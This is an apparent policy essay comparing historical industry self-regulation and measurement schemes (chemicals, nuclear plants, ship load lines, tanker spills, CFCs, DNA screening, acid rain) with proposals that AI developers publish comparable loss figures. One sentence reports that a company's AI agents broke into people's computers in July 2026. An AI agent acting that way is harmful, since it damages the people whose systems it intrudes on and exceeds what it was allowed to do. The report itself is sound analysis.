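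The 2023 standard sets no limit on emissions, and nobody can yet measure its effect on them. The world emitted over 40 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2001.

### The chemical industry without sanctions

Chemical companies had a stronger shared motive than most companies have had over carbon. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careless company could ruin a careful one's reputation. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

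The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed. By the time of the first major study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

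Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways self-regulation programs can go wrong. Bad companies may join to hide among good ones, members may stop trying once they have joined, and companies outside the program may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked the program's results against the government's Toxics Release Inventory. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and products. The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting for their line of business than those that didn't. After joining, members improved more slowly than nonmembers in the simpler comparisons. That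 difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the program did harm is weak. But they found no sign that it helped, although the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half.

Their test could have missed a real benefit if the companies that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using conditions at a company's other plants. If Dow joined because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, that pressure would not directly change what its Louisiana plants emitted. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction. In several versions of the test, members' plants ended up with 7 to 9 percent more toxic air emissions per employee than comparable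 plants. The typical plant was improving by 6 percent a year, so membership would have set it back by at least a year.

The industry later added outside verification and a way to discipline members. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that newer research suggests the changes worked, with members more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

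An AI company with poor safety practices could use a loss figure much as the dirtier chemical companies used Responsible Care. Publishing the figure would make the company look open without requiring it to do any safety work.

### The nuclear operators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The institute inspects and grades each plant about every two years, usually with some engineers on loan from other operators. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

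The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs all this up with its power to shut down a plant. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

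Peer pressure sometimes failed until the commission acted. For years the institute criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top two executives soon left.

American reactors ran at 56 percent of their capacity in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, and since Three Mile Island none has had an accident as serious. The institute can't take all the credit. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and mergers raised output by about 10 percent at the plants they affected.

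The institute keeps its grades from the public. It didn't need unraveling to get operators to disclose, because every operator joined and its inspectors could see what an operator might prefer to hide. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies in 1979, so an operator could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers to it. An AI company that gave a rival similar help could lose customers to it within weeks.

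### How OpenAI's rivals responded

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft was the first to respond to OpenAI. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he reported that MAI-Base-2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text and put the model "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A month earlier, he had told his staff that MAI-Base-2 was stronger. The reported log-perplexity is 0.058 worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's, a gap of about four and a half months at OpenAI's recent rate of improvement.

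This fits the unraveling argument quite well, since Microsoft published a number that showed it was behind. But few companies could have done so as easily. Microsoft is an OpenAI shareholder and cloud partner, and Exame reports that it has a license to OpenAI's technology until 2032. It also divides text into the same tokens as OpenAI, and Suleyman called its access to the test text "a special case". Any other rival can truthfully say that it has no score on OpenAI's test.

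Microsoft had also been publishing figures of this kind before OpenAI asked. In June, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reported bits-per-byte scores for base models on code, mathematics, science and question answering. Anyone can calculate such a score for a base model whose weights are public, so its developer cannot hide the model's loss, and voluntary disclosure is needed only for closed models.

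Anthropic came under pressure almost immediately. Nathan Calvin, also quoted by thezvi, strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained loss figures, and argued that OpenAI's release showed such figures could not be very sensitive commercially. Unraveling is supposed to start this way. Every frontier developer measures loss during training, so none can plausibly claim not to know its own loss.

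Securities law gave Anthropic a better excuse not to publish, but Kaplan published the company's curve with ten days left in the quiet period after its share sale. Either the law evidently did not forbid this, or the company's lawyers thought the risk was worth taking. Securities and Exchange Commission rules protect some factual business information that a company releases during an offering if it has routinely released the same kind before. A company that had published its loss every month for a year would therefore have a better defense than one that started in the weeks around its share sale.

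Anthropic used its own test text and units, so it met the demand for openness without letting anyone rank its base models against OpenAI's. That result is likely when each company chooses its own method, but it needn't be final. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares AI companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases rough and improves as it finds faults. Two curves that readers can't compare are a reasonable first version, provided that a second follows soon rather than after the 22 years that carbon accounting took.

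Google, Meta and xAI appear not to have published comparable figures by 5 December. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, because a model can be very good at predicting false text, but OpenAI proposed the measure as a guide to capability, not truthfulness. Google has, however, released data on how AI performs in its own work, as has OpenAI. Naam draws on both companies' data and complains that Anthropic's are less detailed.

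Google's silence about how well its base models predict code probably doesn't mean the models are poor. Customers can try Gemini before they pay for it, and investors can look at sales, so neither group needs the figure. Rivals, safety researchers and governments want it most, but so far none of them can impose serious consequences on Google for withholding it.

Companies have also published loss figures before and then stopped. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, showed the model's loss on the company's own code, in different units, and Meta published training-loss curves for its Llama 2 models that July. In 2026, Hindustan Times described such data as something frontier labs typically guard as trade secrets. Competition had given companies more to lose by disclosing, and nobody had been penalizing those that didn't.

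Broader transparency scores have not converged either. Stanford researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and risks. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed the companies and the questions between editions, so harder questions may explain part of the fall. The spread within the 2025 edition is stronger evidence. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

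IBM's score has not pushed the other companies to catch up, which suggests that unraveling isn't working here. IBM sells mainly to banks, governments and other cautious organizations that ask where a model's training data came from. Most of the other companies' customers want the most capable model and will accept knowing less about it.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Companies that stay silent about loss must still disclose other things.

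| Rule | Status | What a large developer discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the state's emergency office for incidents and internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new state office for incidents |
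| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Training computation, model size, energy use, a safety framework, a risk report on each model, and serious incidents | Mostly the EU's AI Office |

None of them requires companies to measure progress in a comparable way. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, but lets the company choose the tests and thresholds. Two companies could comply fully without their reports showing whose model was more capable or how fast either was improving. The law also required no such report for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because they used too little computation to count as frontier models.

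The EU code comes closest to a common standard. Training computation can be compared across companies, and developers that sign the safety chapter also estimate when they will reach their next level of risk, which is close to a pacing signal. But each company defines its own levels, and the AI Office does not publish computation figures for individual companies. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines.

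These laws carry penalties that voluntary loss figures lack, such as SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Adding a shared measure to these laws would be a fairly small change. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model, and it must consider widely accepted standards when it does. If developers agreed on how to measure loss, California could refer to their method, much as governments adopted the 2023 climate standard.

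Requiring AI developers to publish their loss would avoid one problem with requiring them to publish safety test results. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a company may look for less information if it has to publish whatever it finds. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, for example, and an AI developer might test less thoroughly for the ability to design pathogens. But a developer can't stop measuring its loss, because its engineers need it to tell whether a training run is working.

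## Industry rules that came before treaties

Even if California adopted the developers' method of measuring loss, a company in Hangzhou could ignore it. A limit normally needs a treaty to reach every country, but companies have sometimes written common rules for their industry before a treaty took effect. The shipping industry did so twice, first on how deeply owners could load a ship and later on who paid for oil spills. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, pooled their production figures for years before the Montreal Protocol. Companies that make DNA to order have screened orders under a common protocol since 2009, and no treaty has followed.

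| Industry | What companies did first | Share of the industry | Treaty adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship loading | A rule on how high a loaded ship should float, 1835 | About two thirds of British and colonial tonnage was on the register behind the rule in 1887 | 1930 |
| Tanker spills | A compensation scheme, 1969 | 97 to 98 percent of tanker tonnage | 1969, in force from 1975 |
| CFCs | Pooled production figures, 1970s | Most Western output | 1987 |
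| Gene synthesis | A common screening protocol, 2009 | About 80 percent of capacity, by the companies' own count | None |

### Loading ships

An overloaded ship floats low and takes on water in rough seas. Nineteenth-century owners earned more from each voyage by overloading, and insurance protected many of them if the ship sank, so the crew bore most of the risk. In 1835 Lloyd's Register, a London society that inspected and graded ships for insurers, set a limit on loading. *The Plimsoll line*, published by Lloyd's Register Foundation, gives the limit as three inches of freeboard (the height of the deck above the water) for every foot of depth in the hold, so a ship with a 20-foot hold needed five feet of freeboard.

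The rule was voluntary, and accounts differ on how well it worked. Lloyd's Register Foundation's history says owners used it extensively until 1880, but the foundation says elsewhere that many owners ignored it and that losses kept rising. Both accounts could be true, since the fleet had more than 36,000 vessels. The best available figure for coverage comes from *Address on the Classification of Shipping*, an 1887 talk by the Scottish shipbuilder Duncan. Lloyd's Register had by then graded 7.1 million of the 10.5 million tons of British and colonial shipping, or 68 percent. That is the share of tonnage on the register, but some of those ships may still have sailed overloaded.

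Owners joined the register because graded ships got better terms for insurance and freight. Those who disliked its standards could go to a competing society or do without a grade. According to Lifeboat Magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission*, a royal commission heard in 1873 that owners were regularly sending several hundred unseaworthy wooden ships to sea. Lloyd's surveyors knew these ships but had no list of them because the owners had withdrawn them from the register, so the voluntary system was weakest for the most dangerous ships.

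Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and member of Parliament, had campaigned for the commission, but at first it disappointed him. Most of its early witnesses opposed a fixed load line. One shipowner expected it to drive British ships to foreign flags, and others said that a rule based only on the depth of the hold would be unfair to well-built ships. The commissioners declined to recommend a fixed line. In 1876, Parliament compromised by requiring every owner to mark a load line but letting the owner decide where to put it. California's SB 53, which lets AI companies choose their own thresholds, is at much the same stage.

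Lloyd's Register then took the measurements that made a better law possible. Its chief surveyor, Benjamin Martell, had his staff record how deeply ships floated at various ports, and used the results to draw up freeboard tables for every type of vessel. A government committee modified the tables after talking to shipowners and shipbuilders, and concluded that general rules were now practical. In 1886 the Board of Trade, the department responsible for shipping, adopted the tables without waiting for a new law. Its *Instructions to Surveyors* told officials to accept a Lloyd's certificate as proof that a ship's line was in the right place and not to detain cargo ships loaded within the tables' limits, while ships without an approved line would get closer attention.

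Parliament made the line compulsory in 1890. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, has Lord Herschell's case for doing so. Investigators had blamed overloading for 30 of the 65 missing ships they examined. Missing ships had cost 944 lives in eight years, so if the same share held for all of them, overloading had killed about 434 people. (Herschell did not claim that this was exact, and ships whose fate was easiest to investigate may not have been typical.)

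The Earl of Ravensworth made two objections that would apply equally to a limit on log-perplexity. He expected shipowners to treat the load line as permission to load down to it, and builders to design ships "simply according to the law, and not for safety". He also pointed out that British ships often spent years abroad, competing for cargo with foreign ships that had no limit.

Britain dealt with part of the second problem through its ports. The *Merchant Shipping Act 1906* applied the British load-line rules to foreign ships in British harbors. But it could not stop another country from writing looser rules, and Germany had already done so. Marine Review (1921) explains that the German tables of 1903 let many ships load considerably deeper, and that neither government could accept the other's rules while the two differed so much. Britain relaxed its own rules, which added an estimated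 million tons to its fleet's carrying capacity (Marine Review, 1921). Much of this was reasonable, because ships had become stronger since the 1880s. Still, people had already been asking for looser British tables, and it took a foreign competitor's rules to bring about a major revision.

Governments began planning a conference on load lines in 1913, but the First World War intervened, as Howard explained in *The British Ambassador (Howard) to the Secretary of State* when Britain revived the idea. The United States and 29 other governments signed a convention on 5 July 1930, according to Hoover's *Message to the Senate Transmitting the International Load Lines Convention* (1931).

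Under the *International Convention Respecting Load Lines, 1930*, a ship needed a survey, a mark and a certificate before it could sail abroad. Certificates lasted up to five years, and members had to accept each other's. Officials in any member's port could check that a visiting ship had a certificate, that the mark was in the right place and that the water did not cover it. A government could let a private society such as Lloyd's Register do the surveying, but had to guarantee the results. After five years, a government could leave the convention with 12 months' notice.

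The convention took over a kind of measurement that a private society had developed, and added a duty to apply it, inspections by other countries and a common level. One member of Parliament hoped that states would use the convention to bring the worst up to the best and not the reverse (Hansard, 1932), a reasonable concern after the German episode. The process took 95 years from the first rule, including 55 before British law settled where the line should go.

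### Paying for oil spills

The tanker industry moved much faster. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tons of crude oil, which fouled beaches in Britain and France. Governments started work on a treaty to make shipowners pay for such damage, but expected it to take years to come into force. In January 1969 seven oil companies signed a stopgap, the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP, and it took effect that October.

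An owner who joined promised to clean up its spills or repay governments that did, up to $100 per gross ton of the ship, with a cap of $10 million. In 1971 cargo owners added a second scheme, CRISTAL, which raised the total available for one spill to $30 million. For a tanker of 60,000 gross tons, the shipowner would have paid up to $6 million and the cargo owners up to $24 million more.

Almost the whole industry joined. *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), a conference paper from the federation that ran TOVALOP, puts the scheme's coverage at 98 percent of the non-communist world's tankers, plus some from the Eastern bloc. Twenty years later the share was still 97 percent, and CRISTAL covered 80 percent of bulk cargoes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*. The oil companies could achieve this because they owned many of the tankers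 and hired most of the rest. CRISTAL paid only if the ship was enrolled in TOVALOP, so an independent owner who stayed out would have had trouble finding cargo. No customer has such leverage over every frontier AI developer, although the few companies that supply their chips might.

TOVALOP made it easier for governments to recover their costs, but its terms were weaker than the treaty's. A minister explained in Hansard (1975) that an owner was liable only if at fault, though the owner had to prove that it was not. The Civil Liability Convention, adopted in November 1969 and in force from 1975, made owners liable regardless of fault and required them to carry insurance, as the IOPC Fund's *Annual Report* (1993) describes. A second convention, in force from 1978, created a fund for claims that the owner's insurance could not cover. Oil importers in the member countries paid for it.

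The industry then rewrote its own schemes to match the conventions. CRISTAL's managers changed its terms to resemble the second convention before that convention came into force, and TOVALOP dropped the requirement of fault in 1978. By 1977 the first convention had replaced TOVALOP in 32 countries, while TOVALOP still covered spills elsewhere. It is easier to hold a stopgap to a standard when there is a finished treaty to compare it with. AI companies have no such text to copy, and their first version of a limit could easily become the model for a treaty.

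The schemes also ended in an orderly way, which temporary arrangements often don't. In November 1996 the members of the tanker owners' federation voted to close TOVALOP on 20 February 1997, and CRISTAL closed the same day, according to Gard's *TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL* (1996). By then, enough countries had joined the conventions for the schemes to end, though an insurer quoted by Oil & Gas Journal warned that nobody was sure what would happen in countries that hadn't joined.

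CRISTAL was still useful in its last months. After the *Sea Empress* spilled oil off Wales in 1996, the treaty fund paid only 75 percent of each proven loss, because it could not tell whether total claims would exceed its limit. CRISTAL had about £20 million available for people who had not received full compensation (IOPC Funds, 1997).

It is less clear whether the stopgap delayed the treaty. A country that had not joined the conventions could still get money from TOVALOP, so it had less reason to join quickly. The first convention did enter into force, but eight years after the wreck, which is slower than seven of the nine arms-control and environmental treaties compared earlier. A single case can't show that TOVALOP was the reason.

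TOVALOP is the best evidence that companies can stand in for a treaty while states get ready. It covered nearly all tanker owners, paid compensation for 27 years and ended once governments had taken over. But tanker owners agreed to pay for accidents, and nobody asked them to carry less oil. Membership cost an owner about as much as an insurance premium and satisfied the owner's customers. An AI company that stopped at a log-perplexity limit would give up its next product. The closest AI equivalent of TOVALOP would be a fund that compensates victims when a company's agents break into their computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Developers could probably set one up within a year, but it would do little to slow them down.

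### Counting chlorofluorocarbons

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. To work out how much CFC had reached the air, scientists needed to know how much the industry had made. The manufacturers, who were already paying for research through their American trade association, agreed to pool their figures. Each company reported its output to an accounting firm, which published the totals.

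One of these reports, Alexander Grant & Company's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), covers the two main CFCs back to 1931. The reporting companies made about 500 tonnes of CFC-12 that year, according to UNFCCC's *Production and Atmospheric Release*. The accountants had to estimate output in countries where companies did not report.

Governments found the manufacturers' figures useful. After a conference in Munich in December 1978, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) asked every government how much CFC its country produced. UNEP published the answers together with the manufacturers' own series.

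As far as the figures show, pooling them did not restrain anyone. The reporting companies' output of the two gases fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 600,000 in 1982, then rose roughly 6 percent a year to about 800,000 in 1987. The fall came mostly from spray cans. American consumers had begun to avoid them, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Use in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam then grew each year until it had made up almost the whole loss.

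The totals gave atmospheric scientists what they needed, but they could not have shown a manufacturer whether a particular rival was cutting back. Antitrust lawyers would have liked individual companies' output to stay hidden, but a pacing agreement could not work that way. The series also left out CFC-113, a solvent that electronics makers were buying in fast-growing amounts, so a limit on the two reported gases would have missed some of the industry's growth.

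Companies can count something honestly while arguing that nobody needs to limit it. In 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association gave a UN committee a paper, *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory*, which reported that ozone measurements showed slight increases. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

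American manufacturers changed their position in September 1986. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 companies that made or used the chemicals, said it would support a reasonable international limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont endorsed international limits the same month.

Science was part of the reason. British researchers had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The American companies also feared new rules that their foreign competitors would not have to obey. An environmental group's lawsuit had pushed the US Environmental Protection Agency into a timetable for deciding on further controls by 1987, and the companies had already watched European competitors go on selling CFCs for spray cans after the 1978 ban.

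DuPont had another reason to want a limit. Around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely, it had cut back its research on substitutes. By 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them unless CFCs were restricted. Historians disagree about how much each motive counted, but the threat of American rules best explains why the companies asked for an *international* limit and why they asked when they did.

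Something similar could happen with AI monitoring. If developers could go beyond a limit only with a better monitoring method than reading a model's written reasoning, that method would be worth a lot of money to whoever had it.

In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to go well beyond what the manufacturers supported. Their protocol covered five CFCs, including the solvent, and three related chemicals called halons. It froze consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels and then required cuts that would reach 50 percent by the late 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out completely, 13 years after making its conditional promise.

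The protocol also dealt with countries that stayed out. It could not take effect until at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it, so no small group of volunteers would bear the cost alone. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing those chemicals from nonmembers. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to a nonmember had to count them as part of its own consumption, which left it less to use at home under its limit. Members would later ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could avoid the import bans by showing that it kept to the same limits.

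A government that refused to join therefore stood to lose foreign customers for its chemicals, then foreign suppliers, and eventually buyers for its refrigerators. Poorer countries complained that they could not afford the change, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol. Companies could not have imposed trade rules like these themselves, because only governments can ban a product from crossing a border.

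### Screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers submit online. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from an American research consortium, says that gene-length pieces arrive in about a week. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London apartment. The segment was harmless alone, but a skilled person could use such pieces to rebuild a virus.

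In November 2009, two groups of companies published rival codes of practice within three weeks of each other. The five members of the larger group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agreed to compare every order with a database of dangerous pathogens and to check who the customer was, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The guidance the US government issued the next year was also voluntary.

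The five companies said they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). The consortium later said on SynBioBeta that it had "grown to represent approximately 80%". Its membership and the industry both grew, so the share may really have stayed the same, but both figures come from the companies.

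Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of safety. A customer who chose a DNA supplier at random would have an 80 percent chance of being checked, but one who wanted to avoid a check would go to the other 20 percent. TOVALOP's 3 percent gap was tolerable because tanker owners did not plan to have spills. An AI company that stays outside a limit to overtake the others is more like the DNA customer who avoids checks.

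The checks are also imperfect. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, disguising them to get past the checks, and 36 suppliers shipped them. A careless or less skilled customer might not have got past the checks. Nobody knows how many dangerous orders the protocol has prevented, since people who expected a refusal may never have ordered.

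Competition makes screening harder to sustain as DNA gets cheaper. If checking an order costs $5, it adds half a percent to the cost of a $1,000 gene but 5 percent to the cost of a $100 one. A supplier that skips the check can offer a lower price, and most honest customers will never notice that the check is missing.

Seventeen years after the protocol, no treaty specifically requires suppliers to screen. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, obliges states to prevent anyone under their control from making such weapons, but lets them decide how. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published a voluntary standard that includes screening. A US policy from the same year was to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed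 compulsory screening in December 2025. If binding rules come, they will probably start with national or European law, as load line rules started with national law.

The lack of a disaster may explain some of the delay. Parliament acted on load lines after hundreds of sailors had drowned. Governments took up oil spills after a wreck, and ozone depletion when the hole over Antarctica was in the news. As far as anyone knows, no mail-order virus has killed anyone. AI falls between these cases, because the incidents of 2026 alarmed governments but did fairly little damage.

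### What the four cases support

Three of these four industries got a treaty, but that is almost no evidence of how often treaties follow industry rules. People remember Plimsoll's line and the CFC makers' reversal because treaties followed, while voluntary rules that didn't lead to a treaty tend to disappear along with the companies that wrote them.

Suppose 100 industries adopt a common measure and 10 of them later get a treaty, while 10 of another 100 industries get a treaty without a measure. The measure made no difference, but someone who studied only the 10 famous successes would find a measure before every treaty and conclude that measuring works. Including one failure, gene synthesis, draws attention to this problem but can't correct for it. A proper test would start with every industry that had adopted a common measure by, say, 1970, and follow all of them.

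The cases are more useful for showing how private measurement led to public law. The link is clearest for load lines, since Parliament could hardly have fixed a line without the surveyors' tables. It is weaker for CFCs. Counting production helped scientists, and it probably helped negotiators who wanted to express limits as a share of past output, but the companies changed sides for other reasons.

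Load lines are also the only case in which an industry's voluntary rule limited how much a company could sell, since a lighter ship earned less per voyage. Many owners ignored the rule, and Parliament eventually had to take the decision away from them. The voluntary schemes that covered most of their industries required less of companies. Tanker owners paid into a common arrangement, CFC makers filled in a form, and DNA companies refused a small number of orders. A limit on log-perplexity is much more like the load line than the other three, which is a reason to doubt that companies would keep to it without a law.

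The load line's history suggests how a government could act before it has a treaty or even a new statute. In 1886 the Board of Trade already had the power to detain dangerous ships, and it used a private society's certificates to decide which ships to leave alone. An AI regulator with general powers over dangerous models could offer to leave developers alone if they held a similar certificate, and look more closely at the rest.

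## Scientific measurement that came before treaties

Lloyd's surveyors inspected British ships at their owners' request, but the scientists who studied acid rain and nuclear tests mostly measured what other countries were doing, often from hundreds of miles away and without permission. Governments shared measurements of both acid rain and nuclear tests for years before they agreed on binding limits, so these cases give some idea of what measurement can do by itself.

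### Whose sulphur was it?

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in a newspaper that Europe's sulphur emissions were making rain and lakes more acid. Sweden took the problem to the OECD, an organization of mostly Western industrial countries. The OECD's air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Swedish delegate won the committee over by pointing out that radioactivity from China's nuclear tests had already been found on other continents.

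Eleven Western European countries then began a joint investigation in 1972. According to di Primio's *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (1996), they estimated their emissions, sampled the air from ground stations and aircraft, and used weather data to model where the sulphur went. The scientists put the results into "blame matrices", tables that show how much of each country's sulphur landed on each of the others.

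Governments could see from these tables how little some of them could achieve alone. Between 70 and 80 percent of the acid that fell on Sweden came from abroad, according to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*. If the share was 75 percent, halving Sweden's own emissions would reduce the acid by only 12.5 percent, while halving every other country's would reduce it by 37.5 percent.

The OECD published the study in 1977. That year, governments extended the work to Eastern Europe through EMEP, a joint monitoring programme with two centres in Norway and one in Moscow. *Acid Rain* (IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, 2018) quotes one participant as saying that the OECD study had ended the controversy over whether pollution crossed borders.

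The measurements did not persuade governments to reduce their emissions. In 1979 they signed a convention promising to try to limit air pollution, but it set no targets. *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025) cites the Swedish negotiator Lars Björkbom, who recalled that a large majority of states, in both East and West, made sure the obligations would be undemanding. The Soviet Union had proposed working together on the environment mainly because it was a safe subject to discuss with the West.

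### Why governments agreed to a cut

West Germany resisted controls in the 1970s and then became one of their strongest supporters. Sprinz and Wahl (1998), in *Reversing Course*, attribute the change to Germany's assessment of the damage to its own forests in the early 1980s. By then the OECD study had been showing for several years that pollution from one country reached others. The Germans acted when they thought it was killing German trees. (The alarm was often exaggerated, and Grennfelt and colleagues say that scientists struggled to establish that acid was the only cause.)

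The flow measurements probably had little to do with the Soviet Union's decision to change sides. Björkbom thought the Soviet bloc wanted to divide NATO when it backed the Nordic proposal that every country cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent. The United States and Britain opposed the proposal, saying the figure had no scientific justification, and many West Germans were protesting against new American missiles at the time.

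Britain questioned the science for longer. At a Royal Society meeting in 1980, after Norwegian scientists presented evidence that acid rain killed fish, a senior member said that "every important result obtained by a non-British scientist, must be confirmed". The British coal and electricity industries paid for a joint study with Norway and Sweden, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and left the main Norwegian conclusions unchanged. It was reasonable to check conclusions that would be expensive to act on, but doing so also delayed the spending.

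Canada and nine European countries met in Ottawa and, without waiting for the doubters, pledged to cut their emissions by at least 30 percent by 1993, as Time's *Diplomacy* reported. They became known as the "30% club". In July 1985 the pledge became a protocol to the convention. Hansard (1985) lists 21 signatories, not including Britain, Poland or the United States. A country could comply by cutting either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders, and EMEP's calculations made the second option possible.

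Czechoslovakia also signed. Bedřich Moldan, a Czech scientist, said at the 2017 symposium recorded in the IVL report that it had been clear at the time that the country could not possibly achieve the cut. Joint measurement evidently didn't stop a government from making a promise it expected to break.

### Did the protocol reduce emissions?

The 21 countries together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half between 1980 and 1993, and every one met the target, according to InforMEA, a guide to environmental treaties. But most were already reducing emissions when they signed. The energy crisis of the 1970s had changed which fuels many countries burned, and *A Tale of Two Collectives* found that most countries had met or passed the 30 percent target by the end of the 1980s. The protocol made a difference only if its members would have emitted more without it.

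Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, compared members of the protocol with nonmembers among 30 European countries. They estimated that the protocol reduced emissions by 3.1 percent a year, or about 22 percent over the eight years from 1986 to 1993, but the margin of error ran from a cut of about 7 percent a year to a rise of 1 percent. In the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) allowed each country's emissions to follow a separate curved trend and found no significant effect.

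Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, thinks trends like these absorb most of the effect they are supposed to isolate. She instead compared each member with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of nonmembers whose emissions had previously followed almost the same path. When she counted from 1980, members' emissions were 23 percent below their synthetic versions' after five years and 22 percent below after ten, but when she counted from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, she found only a small and insignificant reduction.

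All of the difference had therefore appeared by about 1985, when the countries signed. If international cooperation caused it, it did so while governments had shared measurements, a convention without targets and a growing expectation that targets would follow. That would encourage people who want AI companies to start measuring now. But Isaksen acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to join. No study has isolated the effect of EMEP, and doing so would be hard because nearly every European country took part, leaving no comparison group.

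Nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain, show the limits of measurement more clearly. EMEP tracked them across the same borders, but in 1988 governments agreed only to return emissions to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. Morduch and Sandler point out that power plants produced nearly half of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980, while vehicles produced over half of its nitrogen oxides. A government can regulate a few dozen power plants much more easily than millions of drivers.

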